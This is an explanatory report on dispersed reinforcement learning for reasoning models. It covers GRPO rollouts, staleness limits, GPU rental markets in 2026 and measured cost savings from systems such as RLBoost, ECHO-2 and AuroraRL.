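# Dispersed Reinforcement Learning and the Cost of Reaching Frontier Reasoning

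## What is dispersed reinforcement learning, and what would lowering the capital barrier mean?

Dispersed reinforcement learning is a way of training AI models in which computers at several distant sites generate a model's practice attempts, while one tightly connected group of machines, usually at a single site, uses them to update the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks, a checker scores its attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts take up much of the computing time and do not depend on one another, so some researchers hope that small firms, universities and open communities could use cheap, scattered machines to train models that only a few companies can otherwise afford to train. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) raises the wider question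 of whether training can happen "anywhere and everywhere".

### How a reasoning model comes about

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis by international experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular training in using it. Developers then refine the base model through post-training, of which RL is one form. For reasoning, they favour tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Reasoning models learn, largely through this kind of RL, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

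Some developers publish their trained weights, which anyone may download and train further within the terms of the licence. Others keep the weights private and sell access. A newcomer who starts from an open-weight base model can skip pretraining.

The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained a base model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then used RL to turn it into DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights it released in January 2025. The research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the quantities involved from DeepSeek's papers. They are small by the standards of 2026, but they are unusually complete and make a good worked example of the whole sequence.

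### One step of reinforcement learning

Each training step begins when the learner, the tightly connected group of GPUs that updates the model, sends a copy of the current weights to every machine that will generate. Each machine receives some tasks, and for each task the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, including its reasoning and any use of tools. A checker scores the rollouts, the learner uses the scores to make a small change to the weights, and the next step begins from the changed model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies the main difference from pretraining, which runs over a fixed body of data. In RL, the model must produce fresh attempts after every update.

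In Epoch AI's reconstruction of R1, each step used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each, or 65,536 rollouts. Rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens, so over some 8,000 steps the model generated about two trillion tokens, a seventh as many as in V3's pretraining data. Epoch AI took the question and attempt counts from earlier DeepSeek work, and warned that the true batch could be half as large.

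The learner needs many attempts at the same question because it weights each attempt relative to the others. DeepSeek's published method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update pushes the model towards the first and away from the rest. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though it used its full share of GPU time.

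### What can scatter and what cannot

To generate a rollout, which is one attempt at a question, a machine needs the current weights and the question but nothing from any other rollout, so 65,536 rollouts could in principle run in 65,536 places. Within a rollout, tokens must be generated in order because each depends on the ones before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a lower limit on how long one rollout takes, however much hardware is available. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes an RL system built on this independence between rollouts, notes that the learning algorithm works the same wherever the rollouts come from. In tests of another system, *AuroraRL* (2026), the machines generating rollouts were in data centres in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Iceland and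 Australia.

Each finished rollout sent to the learner is a small file containing a few thousand tokens and a score, but the weights the learner sends back are large. A model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes and needs more than eight minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Song and colleagues have the receiving machines pass pieces of the weights to each other, so the learner does not have to send a full copy to every machine.

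The learner's GPUs must exchange data constantly, because each processes part of the batch and all must combine their results before the weights can change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model of V3's size would take about eight days and the pretraining run about 5,000 years. Large models add a second kind of traffic, because they do not fit on one GPU and the parts must pass intermediate results back and forth for nearly every token. For V3, Epoch AI estimated that one portion of that traffic alone took up more than eleven days of a 55-day run, on links over six thousand times faster than the home connection. Researchers have found ways to cut the exchanges drastically, with some loss of quality, but most dispersed RL designs avoid the problem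 by keeping the learner in one place. *AuroraRL* leaves splitting the learner across regions to future work.

Distance still does some damage, because the weights take time to arrive. If the learner waited for every distant machine to load the new model and finish its attempts, expensive GPUs would sit idle. Most systems let the two sides overlap and accept some staleness, the number of updates by which a rollout's weights lag behind the learner's. Song and colleagues give a condition for keeping the learner busy:

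k × T ≥ D + (k × R) / m

Here T is the time for one update, R the number of rollouts an update uses, D the time for new weights to reach the workers and load, m the total rollouts per second from all workers, and k the number of updates between weight releases. In a hypothetical case, an update lasts 60 seconds and uses 1,000 rollouts, and delivery takes 120 seconds. If the learner releases weights after every update, no number of workers is enough, because delivery takes longer than the update. With a release every five updates, 180 of every 300 seconds remain for generating 5,000 rollouts, which requires about 28 rollouts per second. Instant delivery would reduce that to about 17. Slower delivery to distant workers therefore requires more generating capacity, older rollouts, or both.

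Rollouts can become too old to train on. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the results held up with rollouts up to six updates old, but training broke down at eleven.

### Why generation uses more GPU-hours than its arithmetic suggests

Generation takes roughly a quarter of the total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running a typical model forward over one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The learner repeats that forward pass and adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as many FLOP. The learner therefore uses about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with about 2 for generation.

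Generation takes a much larger share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and, for tasks with long outputs, over 90% of a step's duration. They measured 49% themselves, rising to 58% when the answers contained longer reasoning.

Memory speed explains a good part of the gap. For each token it writes, a GPU must read the model's active weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory, then do a modest amount of arithmetic. In the learner the finished text already exists, so one reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the mismatch has worsened, because the arithmetic speed of Nvidia GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. On an H100, a common data-centre GPU,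 even a well-optimised attention routine (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) uses about 35% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, against 80–90% for plain matrix multiplication, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

If generation does a quarter of the FLOP but takes 70% of the time on the same GPUs, its arithmetic units must be working at about a seventh of the rate they reach in the learner. Memory probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In a synchronous run, the update waits for the whole batch, so a few very long rollouts can leave the other machines idle. Operators can narrow the gap by generating many rollouts at once on each GPU, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. This suits RL, where no user is waiting for a reply. V3 is an exception because its unusual attention design needs so much extra arithmetic that arithmetic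 becomes the limit on long texts.

Estimates of how efficiently RL uses GPUs have also changed. In early 2025, Epoch AI thought it unrealistic that R1's RL had run at only 5% of peak arithmetic speed. A year later, two Epoch writers, Denain and Wu (2026), assumed 5–20% for RL in the main text of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and 1–10% in the appendix, against 15–35% for pretraining. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and the difference between the two RL ranges is large enough to change a cost estimate severalfold.

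The economic case for dispersal is that a data-centre GPU is expensive partly because of computing power that generation leaves unused. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that memory-rich consumer devices come closer to the right balance, though even they have more computing power than the job needs, and they lack the memory to hold a frontier model. That lack of memory limits the idea quite severely, because cheap scattered cards can generate rollouts only for models that fit on one card or on a few working together.

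### Three measures of the capital barrier

The capital barrier is the money a developer must commit to reach a given capability. It has three measures, and dispersal may lower one while barely changing another.

Total cost is everything the developer spends to get there. The smallest up-front commitment is what it must put down before it has any results. The two can differ widely. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run cost about $40 million in depreciation and energy, since the machines remained useful afterwards. Costs based on public rental prices were about twice the depreciation figure on average. At that ratio, a renter would have paid some $80 million for the run, which is more than the owner's total cost but a tenth of the owner's initial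 outlay. These are 2023 figures and the sums have grown since, but the relation still holds. Ordinary cloud rental therefore already lowers the up-front commitment. Dispersal could also let developers rent in small lots from many places and use machines that nobody could assemble into a single cluster.

The cost of matching the current frontier keeps rising. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that matches the frontier today would cover only about a sixth of the cost two years later. Meanwhile, any fixed capability becomes cheaper to reach, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the access effect. The paper also describes a performance effect, in which the same efficiency improvements let everyone, including the biggest spenders,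 get better performance from the same budget. A small team can therefore reproduce last year's best reasoning for very little money without getting any closer to this year's.

### Three causes that look like one

When a small team trains a strong reasoning model for little money, it has usually started from a free base model and followed a published recipe. It may also have used cheap, scattered GPUs, and only this last factor is dispersal. Discussions tend to credit all three together. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and decentralised training as reasons why many projects now depend less on large central computing sites.

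For R1, Epoch AI estimated that the GPU time cost about $5.3 million for V3's pretraining and about $1 million for the RL that followed, and judged that a good base model is "most of the difficulty". A capable base model also makes RL faster, because it solves some problems from the start and its scores are informative early, while a weak one fails nearly everything and learns slowly. Anyone who downloaded V3 therefore avoided the larger cost. Free use of scattered machines could then have saved them at most the $1 million, and in practice only the part spent on generation. The proportions may be different for newer models, since developers have steeply raised their RL spending. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in RL compute in developing o3, its 2025 reasoning model.

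The recipe's value is harder to estimate, because it comes from avoiding failed experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. Much of the rest went on finding out what works. A follower who can learn this from a paper might avoid much of that spending. The two Chinese firms are both followers, but they do not clearly support this, because Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. To isolate the effect of dispersal, Song and colleagues run the same training method on the same models, changing only whether the rollouts come from distant workers or a single cluster.

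### The two claims at stake

Two larger claims depend on the answer. The first is that concentrated computing power gives the frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, a lasting lead because nobody else can pay for the next model. The second is that the same concentration leaves governments only a few companies to regulate, with data centres too large to hide. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind the frontier. One claim could fail while the other holds. The labs' lead depends mostly on the cost of matching the frontier, so it could survive a steep fall in the cost of every older capability. That fall would be a bigger problem for regulators, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world, and a dispersed group that trains one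 for a modest sum may never appear on a list of large developers.

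## What does it cost to generate rollouts on rented, scattered GPUs?

A developer who generates rollouts on scattered GPUs rents them by the hour, but the learner trains on finished, usable rollouts. The cost of each usable rollout depends on the GPU's hourly price, its speed, and the share of paid time it spends working. A GPU that rents for an eighth of another's price can therefore produce rollouts that are only slightly cheaper.

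### The rental market in late 2026

Developers can rent GPUs in four main ways. A reserved cluster is a group of many servers joined by a very fast network, which the customer rents for a minimum period. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* covers contracts of one month to five years. Customers usually pay for on-demand capacity by the hour, without a long commitment. Spot capacity is spare hardware that a provider sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. On a GPU marketplace such as vast.ai, many separate owners rent out their machines, including gaming cards. Hyperscalers (large general cloud companies such as Amazon and Google) and neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in GPUs) offer the first three.

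Rented GPUs have no single market price. When S&P Global Energy began publishing daily prices for on-demand and interruptible GPUs in December 2026, it explained that prices vary with chip generation, provider, type of service and contract, which makes them hard to compare. The table below draws on EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), on the neocloud Nebius's new price list as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and on rates that Song and colleagues collected for their experiments. The B200 is a newer data-centre GPU than the H100, the A100 is an older one, and the RTX 5090 is a gaming card.

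| GPU (memory) | Price per GPU-hour | Date (2026) | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | $2.74 | 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
| H100 | $3.53 | 12–18 October | Median of 36 advertised rates | EconoTimes |
| H100 | $4.50 | From 1 October | Nebius on-demand list price | Asianet Newsable |
| B200 (192 GB) | $8.50 | From 1 October | Nebius on-demand list price | Asianet Newsable |
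| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November | Price implied by a market index | EconoTimes |
| A100 (80 GB) | $3.06 | 1 May | Google Cloud | Song and colleagues |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $0.35 | 1 May | vast.ai | Song and colleagues |

The three H100 prices come from the same few weeks, yet the highest is 64% above the lowest. The provider can affect the price more than the chip does. An A100 at Google in May cost more than the average H100 at a neocloud in October, although the H100 is much faster. The RTX 5090 and A100 prices are the oldest in the table, and rents for most data-centre cards rose after May, so the gap between gaming and data-centre cards may have changed since. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists a Chinese quotation from September of 1.92 yuan an hour, or about 27 cents at seven yuan to the dollar, for renting an RTX 4090, the previous generation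 of gaming card. That is in the same range as the RTX 5090 price.

### From the price of an hour to the price of a rollout

Song and colleagues rank their workers by one number, the hourly price divided by the rate at which the worker finishes rollouts, and switch on the cheapest first. They measure the rate in operation, so it already includes delays. It is easier to see where the money goes with the delays written out:

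cost per usable rollout = p / (q × b × s × a)

Here p is the price per hour and q is the number of rollouts the GPU finishes in an hour of uninterrupted work. The other three terms are shares between 0 and 1: b is the share of paid time the GPU spends generating, which falls when it waits for new weights or for the learner; s is the share of that work not lost to interruptions; and a is the share of finished rollouts that the learner accepts. Song and colleagues' learner discards rollouts that are too stale, which the developer has still paid for.

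The example uses an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on either card. The prices come from Song and colleagues, including their representative $2.90 for an H100. All speeds and shares are illustrative assumptions.

| | H100 in a data centre | RTX 5090 on a marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $2.90 | $0.35 |
| Rollouts per hour of uninterrupted work (assumed) | 2,000 | 600 |
| Share of paid time spent generating (assumed) | 95% | 80% |
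| Share of work surviving interruptions (assumed) | 100% | 95% |
| Share of rollouts accepted (assumed) | 98% | 90% |
| Usable rollouts per paid hour | 1,862 | 410 |
| Cost per 1,000 usable rollouts | $1.56 | $0.85 |

The gaming card is 60% cheaper per rollout before the adjustments ($0.58 per thousand against $1.45 for the H100) and 45% cheaper after them. The result depends mostly on the assumed speed. At these prices, the gaming card is cheaper as long as it delivers more than about an eighth of the H100's usable rollouts.

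For a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, Song and colleagues replaced 10 H100s with 76 RTX 5090s, or 7.6 cards for each H100, which is close to that limit. The 76 cards cost $26.60 an hour against $29.00 for the H100s, so the rollouts were about 8% cheaper, and the saving on the whole run was smaller. A rise in the marketplace price from 35 cents to a little over 38 would have eliminated the saving.

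Older data-centre cards don't necessarily make rollouts cheaper either. *AuroraRL* lists two ways of renting 16 GPUs from two providers: 16 H100s for $27 an hour, or eight H100s and eight A100s for $26. It also reports that H100s generate two to three times as fast as older cards such as the A100. If the A100s run at half the speed of the H100s, the mixed set does the work of 12 H100s for 4% less money than the full set of 16, so each rollout costs 28% more.

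The B200 is the most expensive card but may be the cheapest to use. Nebius charges 1.9 times as much for it as for an H100, so it costs less per token if it generates more than 1.9 times as fast. Temple 8, an investor newsletter, reports about 12,300 tokens per second for the B200 and 3,000 for the H100, a ratio of about four. That claim is unverified, and the B200 figure assumes four-bit arithmetic, whereas RL systems usually generate at sixteen bits. At the market-index prices in the table, the B200 costs 3.5 times as much as the H100, so even a fourfold speed advantage would make it only slightly cheaper per token.

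### Spot capacity and interruptions

The largest advertised discounts are on spot capacity. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices for a server with eight H100s. Amazon charged $65.96 an hour on demand and $20.24 for spot, while Google charged $101.62 and $23.78. The discounts are 69% and 77%, but the on-demand prices are very high. Google's spot rate came to $2.97 per GPU, while Parameter, a stock-news site, gives $1.70 as the going rate for an H100 in October. Similarly, *AuroraRL* lists 16 spot H100s at Google for about $64 an hour, more than twice the $27 for 16 on-demand ones at two smaller clouds. A developer who is free to choose any provider should compare spot prices with the cheapest on-demand offer, not with the same provider's on-demand price.

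Estimates of how often providers take spot machines back vary widely. *AuroraRL* puts the rate for H100s at several percent per hour, but also gives a typical lifetime of only a few hours, which implies a much higher rate. Wu and colleagues replayed three two-hour stretches of a real spot-availability record first published in 2023. In the calmest stretch, with about six machines running, the provider took back two, or roughly one for every six machine-hours. In the worst, with fewer than five running on average, it took back nine, or about one per machine-hour. They chose the stretches for contrast, and the record is a few years old, so these rates are better read as a range than as a forecast.

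Even a high interruption rate is tolerable when rollouts are short. An interruption destroys on average about half of a rollout in progress, so the share of work lost is roughly the hourly interruption rate times half the rollout's length in hours. For ten-minute rollouts, a rate of 5% an hour wastes about 0.4% of the work, and one interruption every hour wastes about 8%. Restarting adds to the loss. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026), a system for training image generators, needed up to two minutes to reload a 20-billion-parameter model. A two-hour rollout, such as an extended coding task, would lose far more than a ten-minute one, around a sixth of its work at the rate in Wu and colleagues' calmest period.

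Most of that loss is avoidable. Wu and colleagues have each machine send out its tokens as it writes them, so another machine can continue a half-finished rollout from where it stopped. In one test, they removed three of six spot machines 200 seconds into a training step. Continuing the unfinished rollouts elsewhere cut the resulting delay by 76% compared with restarting them. Song and colleagues also rent about 10% more capacity than the learner needs, which covers the loss of one worker without reorganisation. They don't claim their system would survive losing half its workers at once.

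### Why the cheapest cards often cannot be used

A machine that generates rollouts must hold all of the model's weights in memory, with room left for the rollouts in progress. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes and fits easily on a gaming card with 32. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, which fits on an H100 but not on an RTX 5090, unless the developer compresses the weights or splits them across several cards. The hosting company Hostinger's Hindi product page, *ऑन-डिमांड जीपीयू किराए पर लें*, recommends its cheapest tier, a 24-gigabyte card, for experiments and running small and medium models.

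A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or one terabyte at one byte. Many models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for any one token, but the machine has to keep the rest in memory because the next token may need them. Holding one terabyte would take at least 32 RTX 5090s, not counting the memory needed for the rollouts. If those cards were connected over the internet, generation would be slow, and losing any one card would stop the rest. A server with eight B200s has 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory and avoids both problems.

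Grouping also wastes spot capacity. Lai and colleagues simulated a pool of eight spot GPUs on four machines, for a model that needs two GPUs on the same machine. More than half the time, over 20% of the available GPUs sat idle because they couldn't be paired. The simulation assumed that GPUs come and go evenly across the machines, so the waste could be higher or lower in practice. Groups of eight would presumably be harder to keep complete than pairs.

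Models near the frontier in size call for multi-GPU servers, for which the price gap between scattered and concentrated capacity is much smaller. An H100 costs about eight times as much per hour as an RTX 5090. In *AuroraRL*'s comparison, two eight-GPU servers from different clouds cost 16% to 29% less than the same number of GPUs in a reserved cluster. Single cards are sometimes cheaper than the same cards in a server. In Wu and colleagues' list, a lone spot H100 at Amazon cost $1.76, against $2.53 per card in an eight-GPU machine, though at Google a pair cost more per card than a full server. At this size, developers spread the work across data centres. *AuroraRL* cites Composer 2, a model with just over a trillion parameters from the coding-tool company Cursor, whose RL run used GPUs in three regions because no single region could host the whole job.

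### Minimum terms

Rental terms can matter more to a small developer than the hourly rate. In *AuroraRL*'s comparison, 16 H100s in a tightly networked cluster cost $32 an hour at Amazon, with a 24-hour minimum, and $38 at the neocloud Lambda, with a one-week minimum. Sets of GPUs assembled from two clouds cost $26 to $27 an hour with one-hour billing, but they are connected by a link more than three thousand times slower. For a 48-hour experiment, the scattered H100 set costs about $1,300 and the Amazon cluster about $1,540. Lambda charges for the full week, about $6,400, which is three and a half times the cost of the hours used.

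The one-week commitment is one provider's rule, and anyone who can rent on Amazon's terms pays only about 19% more than for the scattered GPUs. *AuroraRL* notes that large reservations usually require approval from a sales team, and that universities and small organisations often lack the credit or contacts to get it. Part of the price difference is for the network. Hyperbolic, a neocloud, charges $39 an hour for 16 H100s with a fast interconnect and $31 without, but machines that only generate rollouts have little use for the fast interconnect when the model fits inside one server.

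*AuroraRL* does not date these prices. The 16 H100s cost $27 an hour, or $1.69 each, which is well below the October averages, so the prices probably predate most of the 2026 increase. At $2.74 each, the same 16 GPUs would cost about $44 an hour.

### Who supplies idle GPUs, and what happens when inference grows

Spot capacity is whatever the cloud companies have not sold at full price. Marketplaces collect cards from individuals and small operators, and some universities run their own pools, such as one in north-western China where SMM found RTX 4090s at 1.2 yuan an hour. Towards the end of 2026, AI companies that had rented too much computing power became suppliers too. Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some start-ups were quietly looking for other firms to take their spare servers. According to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*,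 a Chinese-language account of that reporting, one of them was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month, and another broker expected firms to rent out their clusters whenever they were not training a new model.

All of these suppliers could also rent their GPUs out for inference, the everyday running of a model to answer users. Generating a rollout is the same work, so the same GPUs suit both. When inference demand rises, fewer GPUs sit idle, and developers of dispersed RL have to outbid companies with paying users.

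Prices in 2026 moved roughly as that would predict. In January, H100s rented for just under $2 an hour and B200s for just under $5, according to Digital Citizen's *nvidia a100 h100 and b200 rental prices rise*. Both fell by about 23% in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May, according to figures from the index provider Ornn in the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October Ornn's rents were above January's by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory. The Russian report, also citing Ornn, gives 54%, 111% and 143%. For the H100, the 35% figure fits better with a rise from just under $2 to $2.74. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, rose steeply over the same months. Inference demand may therefore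 have helped raise rents, but the data cannot separate its effect from that of shortages of chips, power or data-centre space.

Spot capacity shrinks sharply in a shortage because providers have little left to discount. GMT8 Press, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that in early 2026 spot machines were almost gone and some customers were paying Amazon up to $14 an hour for a B200, far more than the typical January rent. Leading neoclouds stopped selling single servers, which a developer of dispersed RL would want. This is hard to reconcile with Ornn's first-quarter dip, unless long contracts and hourly rents moved differently. Committing early did not always protect buyers from high prices, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some were paying more than the on-demand rate to lock in future supply.

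In November, SpaceX, which rents out data centres to other AI companies, cut its rates for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, as Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. It was also looking for tenants for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep, at around $5 an hour. Falling token prices may have contributed, since they leave less money for GPU rent. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek report, token prices had dropped sharply by November, while H100 rents had risen over the year. Even so, the main rental indexes held fairly steady, though most of their data comes from neoclouds.

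Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and for work that depends less on network speed, and rising for large, well-connected clusters. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports the remark as one market participant's observation, and Musk has large clusters to sell. If he is right, GPUs for rollout generation are getting cheaper, as are those for the learner in a small run, which may need only one eight-GPU server.

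## How much does scattering the rollouts cut from the bill for a whole run?

Cheap rollouts reduce only the rollout part of the bill. The developer still has to rent the learner, usually at data-centre prices, so the run can't cost less than that rental.

### A model of the whole bill

Suppose that one cluster does everything and that generation accounts for a share g of its bill. Scattered machines then produce the same usable rollouts for a fraction d of the cost. The new bill, as a fraction of the old one, is

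(1 − g) + g × d

Wu and colleagues found that generation took up to 73% of the time when the same GPUs alternated between generating and training. The developer pays for every GPU in such a cluster the whole time, so generation's share of the time is also its share of the bill. With g at 0.73 and scattered rollouts at 40% of the price, the new bill is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.4, or 0.56 of the old one, which is a saving of 44%. Even free rollouts would save no more than 73%. With g at 0.5, close to what Gholipour and colleagues measured, rollouts at 40% of the price would save 30%, and free ones would save 50%.

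The same arithmetic gives a limit on speed. If other machines do all the generation and the learner never has to wait for them, the run goes at most 1/(1 − g) times as fast, or 3.7 times when g is 0.73.

The formula also assumes that the learner runs as efficiently as before. If late rollouts leave it busy only 80% of the time, its part of the bill rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the saving falls from 44% to 37%.

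The fraction d is usually larger than an advertised discount implies, because rented GPUs are idle part of the time. Lai and colleagues report that spot GPUs are 71.5% cheaper than reserved ones on the big clouds' 2026 price lists. In their work on image generators, though, all the rollouts take about the same time, so the spot GPUs finish together and sit idle while the learner trains. Language models are easier because their rollouts vary widely in length, and the learner can start on the short ones while the long ones are still running.

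Three research groups have measured savings on whole runs, but in different units, so the last column of the table converts them to cuts in the bill. For example, a system that trains on 49% more tokens per dollar cuts the bill by a third, since 1/1.49 is 0.67.

| Experiment | Parameters | Scattered rollout GPUs | Baseline | Reported gain | Cut in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (RLBoost) | 8, 14 and 32 billion | Spot H100s | On-demand H100s doing both jobs | 34%, 49% and 28% more tokens per dollar | 25%, 33% and 22% |
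| Song and colleagues (ECHO-2) | 8 billion | Marketplace RTX 5090s | Google Cloud A100s doing both jobs | 33–36% lower cost | 33–36% |
| Song and colleagues (ECHO-2) | 32 billion | 76 marketplace RTX 5090s | 10 H100s beside the learner | 4.6% lower cost | 4.6% |
| *AuroraRL* | 8 billion | On-demand A100s in another cloud | Reserved cluster of 8 H100s | 1.21 times the tokens per dollar | 17% |
| *AuroraRL* | 14 billion | On-demand A100s in another cloud | Reserved cluster of 16 H100s | 1.59 times the tokens per dollar | 37% |

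### Spot machines beside an on-demand server

Wu and colleagues' RLBoost uses one or two on-demand servers with eight H100s each as the learner and sends rollouts to spot machines with two H100s each. While the spot machines load the new weights at the start of each step, the learner briefly generates rollouts itself, then transfers the unfinished ones to the spot machines and begins to train. Every rollout comes from the latest weights, so none is stale.

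Wu and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models on maths problems. They compared RLBoost with verl, a widely used open-source RL system, running on the on-demand servers alone. RLBoost processed 1.66 times as many tokens per hour as verl at 8 billion parameters, 1.97 times at 14 billion and 1.51 times at 32 billion, while the spot machines added only 18–32% to the hourly bill. Wu and colleagues actually rented the "spot" machines on demand and simulated interruptions by replaying the record described in the previous section.

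Longer rollouts increase g, so they raised the saving, as the formula predicts. At 14 billion parameters, the gain in tokens per dollar rose from 24% to 61% when the limit on answer length went from 5,000 to 14,000 tokens. Scarcity of spot machines lowered the gain, which at the same model size was 53% in a period when they were plentiful and 37% in one when they were scarce.

The baseline price is the weak point of this estimate. Wu and colleagues averaged Amazon's and Google's list prices, which gave $10.47 an hour for an on-demand H100 and $2.66 for a spot one, a 75% discount. Few small developers need to pay $10.47. When the team varied the discount, RLBoost did worse per dollar than the baseline at equal prices and better at a discount of about 30%.

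Their results allow a rough test with other prices. At 14 billion parameters, the reported figures imply an average of about ten spot GPUs beside the eight in the learner, so about 18 GPUs did 1.97 times the work of eight. The next table keeps the spot price at $2.66 and varies only the price of the learner's GPUs, using prices from the previous section.

| On-demand price per H100-hour | Tokens per dollar, against the baseline | Change in the bill |
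|---|---|---|
| $10.47 (average of Amazon and Google) | 1.49 | −33% |
| $8.25 (Amazon) | 1.40 | −28% |
| $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | 1.13 | −11% |
| $2.74 (average neocloud rental, October 2026) | 0.88 | +13% |

The saving disappears at about $3.50. The spot prices date from September 2025, so the lower two rows mix prices from two periods. A neocloud that sells interruptible machines might also offer them for less than $2.66. Even so, most of the saving came from moving work away from an expensive provider. A developer who rented the whole cluster from a cheap provider would also have saved a great deal, without any spot machines.

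### How many workers keep a distant learner busy

ECHO-2 sends rollouts much further away, to gaming cards on slow connections, so it has to accept some staleness. Song and colleagues let the user choose a staleness budget S, the largest number of updates by which a rollout may lag. By default the learner then releases new weights every S − 1 updates. Rearranging their condition from the first section gives the number of rollouts per second that the workers must jointly produce:

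m ≥ (k × R) / (k × T − D)

As before, k is the number of updates between releases, R is the number of rollouts per update, T is the time for one update and D is the delivery time. We add the usual 10% of spare capacity.

In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, each update used 2,048 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 128 problems) and took about 1,630 seconds. The workers could download at only 100 megabits per second, so delivering the 16-gigabyte model took 1,437 seconds in one test. With a budget of three updates, and therefore a release every two, the rule requires 2.2 rollouts per second. Instant delivery would reduce that to about 1.3, so the slow network nearly doubles the number of workers needed.

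Song and colleagues checked the rule by adding workers until the learner stopped waiting, which happened close to the number of workers the rule predicted. They also tested the system with parts switched off. When the learner sent the weights to every worker itself, instead of having workers pass them on, delivery took 1,830 seconds and the learner waited 132 seconds per step. When the scheduler picked workers at random from a pool with mixed prices, instead of taking the cheapest first, each step cost 15% more.

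A larger staleness budget reduces the number of workers needed, but with diminishing returns. At the same update and delivery times, the rule requires 1.5 rollouts per second for a budget of six and 1.4 for a budget of eleven.

### How much staleness the training tolerated

When rollouts could be up to six updates old, scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, stayed within about 5% of those from a run with no staleness. Training broke down at eleven updates, and Song and colleagues tested nothing in between, so the safe limit could be anywhere in that gap. They don't guarantee that the limit applies to other tasks. In a separate analysis they cite, the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to staleness. If so, a developer could use older rollouts by lowering the learning rate, but the run would then need more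 steps and cost more money.

Models trained with ECHO-2 ended up close in quality to those trained with the baseline, verl. On the 2024 AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 29% to 49% with ECHO-2 and to 48% with verl. Its average over five maths benchmarks was 35.8 with ECHO-2 and 35.3 with verl, although individual benchmarks differed by up to seven points in either direction.

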